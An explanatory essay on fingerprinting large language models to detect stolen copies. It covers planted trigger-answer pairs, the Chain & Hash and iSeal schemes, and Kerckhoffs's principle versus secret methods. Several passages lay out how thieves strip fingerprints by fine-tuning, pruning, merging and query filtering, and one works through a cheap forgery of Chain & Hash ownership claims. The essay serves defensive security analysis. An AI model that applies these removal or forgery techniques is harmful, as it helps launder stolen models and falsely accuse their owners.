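# Public methods and secret keys in AI model fingerprinting

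## What a model fingerprint is, and what about it can be kept secret

A model fingerprint is a trait of an AI model that lets its owner recognise a copy. A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training the model to set these numbers is expensive, but anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it for almost nothing, rename it, train it a little further and offer it to the public. The owner then needs to find a trait in the suspect model that would be very unlikely unless the model came from the original.

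*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways that owners lose control of their models. Someone leaks a private model, or someone reuses a public one in breach of its licence. There is a well-known case of each from 2024.

Around 28 January of that year, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People began to suspect a leak because the model scored unusually well and its prompt format matched that of the Paris company Mistral. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old Mistral model, with its numbers rounded to save memory. Mensch also called the copy "watermarked".

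The other case involved a public model. In late May 2024 two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, launched Llama3-V, which takes images as well as text. Within days a Hugging Face user, pzc163, accused them in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work* of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team replied in the same thread that Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code once they had renamed some parameters. A test on ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips gave stronger evidence. The team had taught MiniCPM to read these characters from images it had labelled itself and not yet released. On 1,000 such images the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time, while the overlap between every other pair of models tested was zero. The two models also shared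 182 mistakes, out of 236 for one and 194 for the other. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reported that Garg and Sharma apologised in early June, and TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported their promise to withdraw the model.

MiniCPM's ability to recognize bamboo characters worked as a fingerprint for catching copyists, although nobody had taught it the skill for that purpose. It helped a great deal that no outsider had the images of the characters.

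### Kinds of fingerprint

Mensch used the word "watermarked", but researchers don't use "watermark" and "fingerprint" consistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, note that the same technique, training a model to give a set response to a trigger, is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They would reserve "fingerprint" for traits that exist without any tampering, though Xu and colleagues also use it for planted traits.

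It is simpler to distinguish watermarks from fingerprints by what they identify. A watermark is a signal in content, such as text or an image, that shows which system produced it, while a fingerprint identifies a model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) make the same distinction in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. By this definition, many published "model watermarks" are fingerprints.

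An intrinsic fingerprint is one the owner finds without changing the model, as with the bamboo characters. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic version called TOPF. TOPF takes a suspect model's answers and computes how probable each successive token (a word or piece of a word) is under the owner's model and a few unrelated public models. Derived models tend to keep the probability patterns of their source. With false accusations held to 3%, TOPF identified every derived variant of Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% of the variants of Llama-3.1-8B.

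The owner plants other fingerprints in the model. The most common kind is the memorised fingerprint, a response that the owner trains the model to give to a particular query. An owner can also write a message directly into the weights of one layer.

A separate choice is whether a check reads the suspect model's weights or only sends it queries. A thief who sells a model's answers over the internet has no reason to hand over the weights. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that courts should be wary of ordering disclosure, since a dishonest claimant could use a lawsuit to steal a rival's model. Most recent work on language models therefore assumes that the owner can only send queries.

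### A toy fingerprint from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to give its chatbot model to a hosting partner. The company writes a question that few people would ever type: "What should a lighthouse keeper plant by the north wall?" The model would normally answer ivy, or perhaps kale, but the company picks "rhubarb" as the answer.

A random word would be a more distinctive answer, but forcing a model to give absurd answers to natural questions damages it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found that models lost a good deal of quality after about 256 such pairs. They instead ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones that together hold 80% of it, and drew at random from the next three. This produces an answer that makes sense but seldom occurs. They planted 24,576 pairs this way in an eight-billion-parameter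 Llama model without a significant drop in performance.

The toy owner needs only ten pairs. It fine-tunes the model on them, which means training the finished model further, to minimise the sum of −log p(answer | question) over the ten pairs. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the planted answer, so the sum approaches zero as each answer becomes nearly certain. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the owner can mix in ordinary text from the unmarked model and, after each training step, move the weights part of the way back towards their old values.

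Months later, a cheap service appears whose replies sound familiar. The owner sends it the ten questions and counts how many replies begin with the planted word. *DNF* (2026), another scheme of this type, calls the share of triggers that produce the planted answer the "fingerprint success rate".

How many matches are enough? Russinovich and colleagues work through exactly this case and settle on two out of ten. In their tests an unmarked model gave the planted answer to a question less than once in a thousand tries. Taking p = 0.001 and treating the questions as independent, the chance that an innocent model produces two or more matches is

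1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. A marked model that gives each planted answer 90% of the time passes the same threshold with probability above 0.9999. There is slack for damage, too. If the thief's own training cut that 90% to 30%, two matches would still turn up in about 85% of checks. A threshold of five would push false alarms below one in a trillion, but the owner would then catch the weakened copy only 15% of the time.

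With more pairs, the owner doesn't need to measure how often other models match by chance. Nasery and colleagues point out that if the owner draws each answer at random from k candidates and keeps the draw secret, no other model can be expected to match more than one time in k. For M pairs and a threshold of m matches, the false positive rate is then at most exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²). With 1,024 pairs, three candidates for each and a threshold of half the pairs, the rate is less than one in 10^24. The bound holds only if the draw stays secret, because a rival who knew the answers could train them into an innocent model.

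### Method, key and reference material

The owner of the toy fingerprint could try to hide three things: the method, the key, and the reference material. The method is the general procedure, which is to write natural questions, pair them with unlikely words, fine-tune the model on the pairs, ask the questions again later, and require two matches. The key is the whole list of ten questions and answers, though some papers use "key" for the question alone. The reference material is everything else the owner holds back, most importantly the model from before it was marked. Anyone with both versions could subtract one set of weights from the other and see what the marking changed.

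This last category can now include the clean version of a language model, since owners often mark a finished model by fine-tuning it and can keep the unmarked version secret. The unreleased bamboo images were also reference material. Image watermarking has long had detectors that compare a marked picture with the clean original, but Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, reasoned that a neural network is marked during training, so no clean original exists. They therefore thought the category was empty for neural networks.

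A secret can fairly be called a key if its owner drew it at random and could draw another. iSeal, a scheme by Xiong and colleagues, clearly has such a key. It puts a prompt through an encoder, a small scrambling network kept outside the model, and trains the model to recover the original text. A standard cryptographic function generates the encoder's weights from the key, a secret of 32 hexadecimal digits. Even an attacker who knows the full design faces 16^32 possible keys, roughly 3 × 10^38.

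*RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) is harder to classify. It writes a message into one layer of a network and later reads it back from the weights (the paper calls this a watermark, though it identifies the model). An earlier scheme used a matrix of random numbers to read the message, and that matrix was plainly a key. Attackers could overwrite the mark by embedding their own message with a new matrix. Wang and Kerschbaum replaced the matrix with a small neural network, the extractor, and trained it alongside the model. The extractor outputs the owner's message when given the marked weights and random messages when given the weights of other models. They still recovered every bit of a 256-bit message on all three benchmarks after trying to overwrite the mark. The attacker in that test knew the training data, the marked layer and everything else except the extractor's parameters, which "serve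 as our message extraction key".

Those parameters are formally a key, because they are secret and belong to one model. But they came from a training run, not from a set of known size, and it is hard to say how many other extractors would read the same mark. Wang and Kerschbaum argue that two runs will almost never produce the same extractor. This is reassuring about two honest owners ending up with the same key by accident, but less so about an attacker, who may need only an extractor that behaves similarly.

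TOPF is even less clear-cut, and much of its secrecy looks more like hiding the method than holding a key. It uses a trained encoder to compare probability patterns, and Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the owner's "secret verification mechanisms". But the prompts are open-source, the comparison models are public, and the attacker already has the owner's model. Only the trained encoder and the choice of comparison models stay hidden. Someone who knew the method could train an encoder of the same design, though it would take experiments to show whether it was close enough to the owner's to plan an evasion around.

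### What each side can do

An attacker with weight access can read, run and change every parameter of the model. (Running the owner's checking tool is a different power, detector access, and a thief may have one without the other.) The main moves, and the owner's usual replies, are these:

- Read the model. The attacker can run it offline on any number of prompts and look for answers that come out with suspicious certainty. The owner can keep part of the secret outside the weights, as iSeal does with its encoder.
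- Fine-tune it on other data, which may wash out the planted pairs. The owner can plant more of them. Of 8,192 pairs that Nasery and colleagues planted, over 60% survived a standard round of fine-tuning.
- Prune it, by setting small weights to zero, or quantise it, as with miqu. The owner can spread the mark over many weights and add error-correcting codes. Li and colleagues report a mark in the weights that came through intact after pruning removed 10 to 20% of its layer.
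- Merge it with a related model by combining their weights. The owner can rehearse such merges while planting the fingerprint.
- Filter the inputs, refusing any query that looks odd. The owner can write questions that pass for ordinary traffic, which is why the toy example uses a lighthouse keeper and not a string of gibberish.
- Filter or restyle the outputs, for instance with a standing instruction to begin every reply with a fixed word. Russinovich and colleagues train their pairs under many such instructions so that the planted answer overrides them. An owner can also accept the answer anywhere in the reply, at some cost in false matches.
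- Compare copies. Owners often mark each host's copy differently to see who leaked, and hosts who pool their copies can suppress any answer on which they disagree. The owner can give each pair to a random subset of copies, so that colluders share some without knowing which.

The attacker has an advantage over the owner, who usually sees only the model's answers, pays for each query, may run into rate limits, and must eventually convince an outsider. The attacker's main constraint is that the stolen model has to stay useful. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores an attack on both the share of fingerprint checks that fail (its attack success rate) and how much of the model's ordinary performance remains (its utility). It also assumes that the attacker has no other model of equal quality, since an attacker who had one could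 use it to rephrase every answer from the stolen model, and would have little need to steal one.

Their remaining assumptions are that the attacker has the weights and knows the procedure, and that only the random choices behind the fingerprint stay secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Russinovich and colleagues also adopt it and reject security through obscurity, which means relying on the attacker not knowing how a protection works. TOPF makes a much less demanding assumption.

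The rule is harder to apply to models. It does not clearly cover reference material, which is neither procedure nor key. And a thief who intercepts an encrypted letter does not normally get the key with it, whereas a thief who steals the toy model gets weights trained to produce "rhubarb" on cue. That thief may also have read the paper, and so know that about ten harmless-looking questions have odd answers and that two matches are enough to establish theft, lacking only the list of questions and answers. Should a fingerprint have to stay secure against such a thief, and can any fingerprint do so?

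## The case for assuming that the attacker knows the method

Kerckhoffs's principle began as military advice. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs tried to explain to the French army why its ciphers were weak. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* describes him as a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. He had in mind the commanders of an army, who need one system that will serve all of them for years, unlike two people who exchange a few secret letters and can change their arrangements whenever they like.

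Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a system. He thought everyone already accepted three of them: it should work over the telegraph, one person should be able to carry and operate it, and it should be easy to use. The other three were controversial. The cipher should be unbreakable in practice, even if not in mathematical theory. The system should not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

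Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines needed to run a cipher, not the key. The more officers hold a code dictionary, the more likely the enemy is to capture one, even if every clerk is honest. Kerckhoffs would have scrapped the dictionary the French army was using for that reason alone. He wanted a procedure that military schools could teach openly, pupils could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy.

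Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) made the rule a mathematical assumption. It defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each possible key, together with the probability of choosing each key. It assumes that the enemy knows the family and the probabilities, and lacks only the key that the sender chose. Secrecy therefore comes from the other keys that the sender might have chosen. A system with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse its transformation.

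Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He replied that this ignorance can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker can't tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type is one more thing to guess. He also called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an enemy will eventually find out any system.

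Treating the method as part of the key gives a rough estimate of how much hiding it helps. Suppose a thief knows that the owner used one of sixteen published fingerprinting schemes, but not which. Hiding the choice multiplies the number of possibilities by at most sixteen. Adding one hexadecimal digit to a key multiplies it by sixteen too, and iSeal's key already has 32 digits. The benefit of hiding an unpublished scheme is harder to estimate, because the thief may not think of it at all.

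Shannon's assumption carries over to fingerprints more easily than his theorems do. He deliberately left out "concealment systems" such as invisible ink, in which the sender hides the existence of a message, and called them "primarily a psychological problem". A planted fingerprint is partly a concealment system. The question about what a lighthouse keeper should plant by the north wall is not encrypted, so it is safe only as long as the thief doesn't think to ask it.

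Computer scientists took up the rule in the 1970s. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made "open design" one of eight protection principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017) still taught from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to depend on secret keys or passwords rather than a secret mechanism, because keys and passwords are easier to protect. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for them. They also thought it unrealistic to try to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. A footnote acknowledged that some people, especially those used to military security, agreed that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy but would still keep its design secret, to make break-ins harder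 and more likely to be noticed.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers could learn from this history. They write about openness in AI generally, not about fingerprints in particular. They call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense correct", because attackers must first work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on secrecy because it is risky and can give the owner a false sense of security.

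Hall and colleagues use anonymisation as a cautionary example. Organisations once thought that anonymising sensitive data made it acceptable to publish, until researchers identified people in data sets from AOL, Netflix and others. Because the researchers published their attacks, the field learned that the techniques were unreliable and began to look for ones with precise mathematical guarantees. Hall and colleagues also recommend that AI developers adopt the security practice of stating a threat model, which specifies the attackers a design should withstand and, just as importantly, those it does not cover.

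### Which of these reasons apply to fingerprints

Kerckhoffs worried about leaks because every correspondent needed a copy of the system. A fingerprinting method is easier to keep secret when only the model's owner runs the check, since customers can use the model without knowing about the method. A company could in principle confine it to a few engineers. Secrecy gets harder once someone else has to run the check, such as a court's expert or a website that screens uploaded models. It also gets harder with time, since engineers change employers and other researchers may discover the same technique.

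A method and a key can both leak, but the usual reason for relying on the key is that it takes almost no effort to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that keys be easy to change. An army that loses a key can encrypt later orders with a new one, although it can't protect orders the enemy has already intercepted.

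A fingerprint in released weights is like those intercepted orders because the owner can't replace it in copies that others already have. The owner can plant new questions in the next version of the model, but a copy stolen last year will still contain last year's questions. If the list of questions leaks, the thief can train the answers away or block the questions.

An owner can prepare for this by planting many more pairs than any one check needs and using them in batches. The 24,576 pairs that Nasery and colleagues planted in one model would allow more than 2,000 separate checks of ten questions, though this gives the owner no way to make more keys. The spare keys help if one batch leaks, for instance because the owner had to show it in court, but not if the whole list leaks or someone works out how to find planted pairs in general.

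Some army officers were willing to accept a breakable cipher because they could always switch to a new key. Kerckhoffs called this a "deceptive advantage" that nobody should count on in the confusion of a long campaign. The owner of a released model has even less reason to count on changing keys.

One of the main arguments for public methods is much weaker for fingerprints than for ciphers, because the owner can't change the key in a released copy. But a secret method is no safer, because the owner can't change that either. A key protects one model, whereas a company will probably use the same method on all of its models. If the method only works while it is secret, a single leak exposes them all.

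A short secret should also be easier to guard than a long one. The ten questions and answers of the toy fingerprint would fit on an index card, while a design is spread over code, documents and the memories of everyone who worked on it. But the owner must also guard the unmarked version of the model, which is as large as the marked one, and the people who trained it may have left copies on several machines. And keeping the questions and answers secret only helps if nobody can work them out from the weights.

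The argument that outsiders find flaws has better support. Kerckhoffs recounts that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch from a French military attaché reached the war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer, his own son, to try to read the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded within a few hours.

Saltzer and Schroeder explain that the owners of a system tend to miss such weaknesses because people don't try to break in during normal use. Similarly, a model owner who puts the ten questions to an untouched copy and gets ten correct answers learns that the training worked, but not what a thief could do. Someone has to attack the fingerprint to find that out, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues later attacked Chain & Hash successfully.

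Publishing a flaw is less useful when nobody can repair it, though. Hall and colleagues describe the usual compromise in computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. A stolen model will never receive the fix. An attack paper therefore improves the next generation of fingerprints but also shows thieves how to remove the fingerprints from models they already have. Hall and colleagues also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers promptly fix the flaws found.

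They describe another difficulty that they think has no good counterpart in security. Developers judge AI systems by metrics, and anyone who knows the metric can game it. A fingerprint check is one such metric. If a host knows that the owner looks only at the first word of each reply, the host can defeat the check by having the model begin every reply with a greeting.

A public method is easier to defend before a judge. Most people can't assess encryption themselves, and Hall and colleagues argue that they rely instead on open standards and expert review. Someone accused of stealing a model needs similar protection. If the owner says only that a confidential test came out positive, the accused can't challenge the result. If the method is public, a defence expert can run the same test on unrelated models and measure how often it gives a false positive.

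The owner could instead reveal the method only at the trial, but would then have to show that nobody had designed the test afterward to fit the accused model. Anyone who has seen the model's replies can easily write a list of strange questions and claim that the answers were planted. Chain & Hash is an attempt to rule out this kind of cheating with a public method.

### How Chain & Hash works

Russinovich and colleagues make Kerckhoffs's rule an explicit requirement, which they call algorithm transparency. Someone who knows exactly how the owner generates fingerprints should still be unable to find them, remove them or block the check without significantly damaging the model. The researchers include the condition about damage because they accept that no fingerprint can survive a host who gives the same reply to everything.

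The owner starts by writing a set of questions, Q, and a list, T, of 256 possible answers, which may be words, phrases or single tokens. A public formula decides which answer goes with which question. For each question qᵢ the owner computes

Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ T),

where ‖ means joining pieces of text end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function. It turns any text into a 256-bit number that looks random, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different number. The last byte of Hᵢ is a number from 0 to 255, and the answer at that place in the list becomes the planted answer to qᵢ.

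The toy company chose "rhubarb" as the answer to its lighthouse question. Under Chain & Hash, it would instead put "rhubarb" on a list with 255 other words and accept whichever word the formula picked, perhaps "turbine". The name includes "chain" because each hash covers all ten questions and the whole list, so correcting a comma in one question would reassign all ten answers.

Without the hash, a dishonest claimant could easily forge a fingerprint by asking someone else's model ten odd questions, writing down the replies, and presenting them as a fingerprint planted long ago. The hash prevents the claimant from choosing the answers freely, and it would seem that only someone who had trained the model could make it give the answers the formula requires.

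Once the formula has assigned the answers, the owner fine-tunes the model on the question-answer pairs. Russinovich and colleagues add a few random tokens before and after each question, which helps the fingerprint survive later fine-tuning. They also penalise changes in how the model responds to ordinary prompts. For the questions, they tried both natural language and strings of ten random tokens. A host can filter out the random strings more easily, but models learn them faster and forget them more slowly.

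To claim a suspect model, the owner hands over Q and T. Anyone can then recompute the ten answers, put the questions to the model and count the replies that begin with the right answer. Two matches out of ten are enough, as with the toy fingerprint. An innocent model that gives each planted answer once in a thousand tries will reach two matches about 4.5 times in 100,000.

That rate assumes that the owner asks each question once. After a thief has fine-tuned a copy, the planted answers may appear so rarely that the owner has to repeat the questions. Russinovich and colleagues report that to have a 99% chance of matching two questions on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, an owner would need up to 25 rounds of random-token questions or up to 117 rounds of natural ones.

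Repeated asking also gives an innocent model more chances to match by accident. If a question counts as matched when the planted answer turns up in any round, a chance of one in a thousand per try would raise the rate of false accusations to about 2.4% over 25 rounds and about 30% over 117. The true chance may be far lower, since Russinovich and colleagues found it close to zero in models without the fingerprint. At one in 100,000 per try, 117 rounds would produce only about 6 false accusations in 100,000. But an owner who plans to ask that often should first measure the chance on unrelated models, because knowing only that it is below one in a thousand is no longer enough.

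### Forging a Chain & Hash fingerprint

The discussion so far concerns accidental matches. Russinovich and colleagues also claim that two matches prove ownership even when someone is trying to cheat, because an adversary "cannot practically find multiple chained questions that would yield the correct response". They support this with a bound of (1/256)^k on the probability that a model matches on all k questions when nobody has trained them into it. For ten questions, this is about one in 10^24. But that figure is for matching on all ten questions, and the rule requires only two matches.

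A separate calculation, which is not theirs, gives the odds under the actual rule. The claimant supplies both the questions and the answer list, so a false claimant can write ten easy questions that call for a one-word answer, ask the model, and put its replies ("Paris", "oxygen" and so on) on the list of 256. For each question, the formula then has a 1 in 256 chance of picking the answer that the model gives anyway. The chance of at least two matches is

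1 − (255/256)^10 − 10 · (1/256) · (255/256)^9 ≈ 0.00067,

or about 1 in 1,500. If the attempt fails, the forger swaps two entries in the list, which changes every hash, and tries again. This doesn't require any training or even another query to the model, since the ten replies stay the same. On average the forger needs about 1,500 tries, or 15,000 hashes, which an ordinary laptop can compute in well under a second.

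The false accusation rate of 4.5 in 100,000 doesn't protect against this, because it applies to an honest owner who chose the questions without looking at the suspect model. The forger picks questions for which the chance of a match is 1 in 256 instead of 1 in 1,000, and can draw again until two of them match. Requiring odd questions wouldn't help much, since the forger can also put a model's reply to gibberish on the list. A judge would also have to check that the 256 entries are really different, because padding the list with variants of "Paris" would improve the forger's odds further.

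Requiring more matches makes forgery harder, but it also makes a weakened copy harder for the true owner to recognise. The table shows both effects for ten questions. As in the toy example, an intact copy gives each planted answer 90% of the time, and a weakened copy does so 30% of the time.

| Matches required | Forger's average number of tries | Owner's success, intact copy | Owner's success, weakened copy |
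|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 3 | 140,000 | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 5 | 4.4 billion | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 8 | 4 × 10^17 | 93% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 35% | under 0.001% |

Requiring even five matches would not be safe, since a single graphics card could make 4.4 billion tries in minutes. Requiring eight would probably deter most forgers, but the owner would then almost never catch a weakened copy.

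Asking more questions solves the problem better than setting a stricter threshold for ten questions. With 100 questions and a threshold of 20 matches, the forger's chance falls below one in 10^27 per try, while a weakened copy would still pass about 99% of the time. Russinovich and colleagues tested sets of 100 questions on a Llama 3 model. The largest drop in its benchmark scores was 3.6%, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The weakness is therefore in the threshold, and keeping the formula secret would be a poor way to fix it, because the judge has to know the formula anyway.

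The weak threshold also undermines Chain & Hash's method for settling disputes. A thief with the weights can always fine-tune a second fingerprint into the stolen model, so both parties may pass the test. Russinovich and colleagues propose that each party then publish its own model. The true owner's fingerprint should appear in both models, and the thief's only in the stolen one. This works only if nobody can show a fingerprint in a model they didn't train. Under the rule of two in ten, a forger can search for a set of questions that passes the test on the owner's original release, and the same easy answers will usually match in later copies.

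Suppose instead that claimants had to register their questions and answer lists before the disputed model came out. They could register a hash to keep the questions secret. A forger could then no longer fit the list to that model's replies. But registration would not be enough by itself, because the forger could run the search on an older model. Nearly every competent model says that the capital of France is Paris, so a set that produces two matches this year will probably produce them next year too.

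The judge would also have to put the ten questions to several unrelated models. If they produced the same two matches, the matches would prove nothing. To pass both tests, a forger would have to predict, before seeing the new model, an answer that it gives and others don't. The chance of success for any one registered set would then fall back to roughly one in 22,000, the same as for an honest accident. A forger who registered 22,000 different sets could still expect about one to succeed, so the registry would have to charge for each entry or tell the judge how many the claimant had made.

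## The case for keeping the method secret as well

The better argument for secrecy, which Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in their footnote, is that an owner can build a fingerprint that ought to survive a thief who knows the method, and then keep the method secret anyway. Relying on secrecy alone is a weak response to Kerckhoffs, because a single leak would defeat the fingerprint.

If the owner treats the method's secrecy as an extra layer of protection on top of the secret key, a leak of the method removes only that layer. Hiding the method also can't make the fingerprint easier to remove, since a thief who knows the method can do everything an uninformed thief can. Critics therefore have to show that hiding the method adds very little protection or that it harms the owner in some other way.

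Keeping the method secret may help more than Shannon's way of counting suggests, because a thief who has just removed a fingerprint sees the same model as before and so cannot tell that the removal worked. By Shannon's count, hiding which of sixteen known schemes the owner used adds only as much secrecy as one more hexadecimal digit of key. That count assumes that the attacker can recognize a right guess, as a codebreaker can when the right key produces a readable message.

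### What a thief learns from each attempt

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security at the White House, tried to reconcile two slogans: "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article. Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases:

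| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy works best against a first attack and loses value when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) lists three features that often distinguish computer security from physical security: attackers try many times, learn from each try, and tell each other what they learned. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms are all open to repeated attacks of this kind.

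Dave Aitel, a security researcher, objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's system. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes the exchange. Both points apply to fingerprinting. The stolen model sits on the thief's machine, so the thief can alter it as often as they like. But the owner runs the check and doesn't announce the result, so the thief doesn't find out which alterations worked and has nothing useful to tell other thieves.

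A thief who knows the fingerprinting method can try to remove the owner's fingerprint without knowing the secret key. They can write their own questions and answers, train the stolen model on them using the owner's procedure, and try removal techniques until the model stops giving those answers. By then, it has probably stopped giving the owner's answers too. Keeping the method secret as well as the key prevents the thief from using this test to judge whether the fingerprint is gone.

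An example with invented numbers shows how much rehearsal helps a thief. Suppose that each round of removal training halves the rate at which the toy model gives its planted answers, starting from 90%, and lowers its benchmark score by one point. After five rounds the rate is just under 3%, and the owner has only about a 3% chance of getting two matches out of ten. A thief who has rehearsed knows to stop there. Without rehearsal, the thief might stop after two rounds, which leaves the owner a 70% chance of catching them, or continue for ten and lose five more points with almost no further benefit.

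Swire thought surveillance was the clearest case for secrecy. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he had already distinguished it from other defences by what attackers learn. Eavesdropping fails if the target finds out how it works. A model owner who quietly queries a suspect service is in much the same position.

Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog review of the article, objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. A fingerprint owner could easily guess too low, because a host can log every query. Under Chain & Hash, an owner may have to put the same ten unusual questions to a fine-tuned copy 25 times or more, which could show the host which questions to block. Enforcement also gives information away. If the owner sues one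 thief and leaves another alone, the two can compare what they did to their copies. If a model-sharing website rejects uploads that carry the mark, a thief can keep altering and re-uploading the model until the site accepts it.

### Invented streets and words

Publishers of maps and reference books have long checked for copying by inventing a street or a word, printing it among thousands of real ones, and looking for it in competitors' products. The fake entry's only protection is that the copyist doesn't know where to look. The method can work well. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, put fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them turned up in a directory published by a competitor, Feist. Rural still lost in the US Supreme Court in 1991, because copyright did not cover its listings.

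Everyone in publishing knows that reference works sometimes include invented entries, so only the details are secret, and a small leak can be enough to expose them. In 2005, news leaked that the New Oxford American Dictionary contained an invented word beginning with E. Henry Alford described in The New Yorker how an investigator went through the roughly 3,000 entries under that letter. The investigator discarded familiar words and any that appeared in another large dictionary, checked the rest, and sent six candidates to experts. Most of the experts picked "esquivalience", and the dictionary's editor confirmed it.

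A leaked detail about a fingerprinting method could narrow a thief's search in the same way. A thief who knows that the owner plants unlikely one-word answers to natural questions can ask the stolen model and several unrelated models many such questions, then examine the answers that only the stolen model gives.

### Anderson's argument that openness makes no difference

Secrecy slows down both the people who would report flaws and the thieves who would exploit them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argued that these two effects cancel exactly under ideal conditions. He based this on an existing model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it and remove bugs, including those that let attackers in.

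1. Suppose that a random test exposes bug i with a small probability Eᵢ. The chance that nobody has found it after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt).
2. The expected number of failures in the next test is the sum of Eᵢe^(−Eᵢt) over all the bugs. Testers have already removed most bugs that turn up more often than once in t tests, and much rarer ones add little to the sum.
3. In a large system, with bugs of every degree of rarity, the sum comes to roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Reliability therefore grows only in proportion to testing. A system meant to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least that many hours of tests.
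4. Now close the system, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Each Eᵢ becomes Eᵢ/λ, and the failure rate becomes (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is K/t again.

The defenders of a closed system have removed fewer bugs, but attackers take correspondingly longer to find the ones that remain. If λ is 5, a bug that takes ten minutes to find in an open system takes fifty in a closed one, for defenders and attackers alike.

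The cancellation depends on the defenders also lacking full knowledge of the system. If they test with that knowledge and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' success rate falls to K/λt. A company hopes for this result when its own engineers attack a fingerprint whose method nobody else knows. Anderson answers that, for commercial software, a few dozen inside testers matter little compared with tens of thousands of outside ones, even if λ is as high as 100.

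An owner who keeps the method secret gets no help from outside testers. The same model gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. Suppose in-house engineers would test a secret method for h hours, while a public method would be tested for H hours in total. The attacker's expected wait is λh/K if the method is secret and H/K if it is public, so secrecy is better when λ is greater than H/h. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If λ is 5, the owner would have to do more than a fifth of the testing that a public method would attract. A large AI company could probably manage that for a method that only a few academic groups would otherwise study, but a start-up probably couldn't. λ may also be higher for fingerprints than for software, since outsiders can't see whether an attack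 has worked.

### Where fingerprints depart from the ideal case

Anderson wanted the result to draw attention to the conditions that upset the balance. He assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that defenders fix them immediately. Most of these assumptions fail for fingerprints, and the failures don't all favour the same side.

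The assumption that published flaws get fixed does not hold for stolen models, which, like unpatched software, never receive the fixes. This favours secrecy. Anderson reports a "disturbing" argument by Eric Rescorla that publishing and fixing flaws may do net harm if the flaws are truly independent, because patched software becomes only slightly harder to attack while unpatched software becomes trivially easy to attack.

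The assumption that a system has many independent flaws does not hold for fingerprinting, and this favours openness. A fingerprinting method is a small design with perhaps a handful of important weaknesses, and any one of them may expose every mark the owner has planted. Anderson's example is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For about twenty years, few people outside the payment industry paid any attention to their design, so the lack of published attacks was very little evidence that they were secure. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, soon found many more, and left the technology "largely ineffective".

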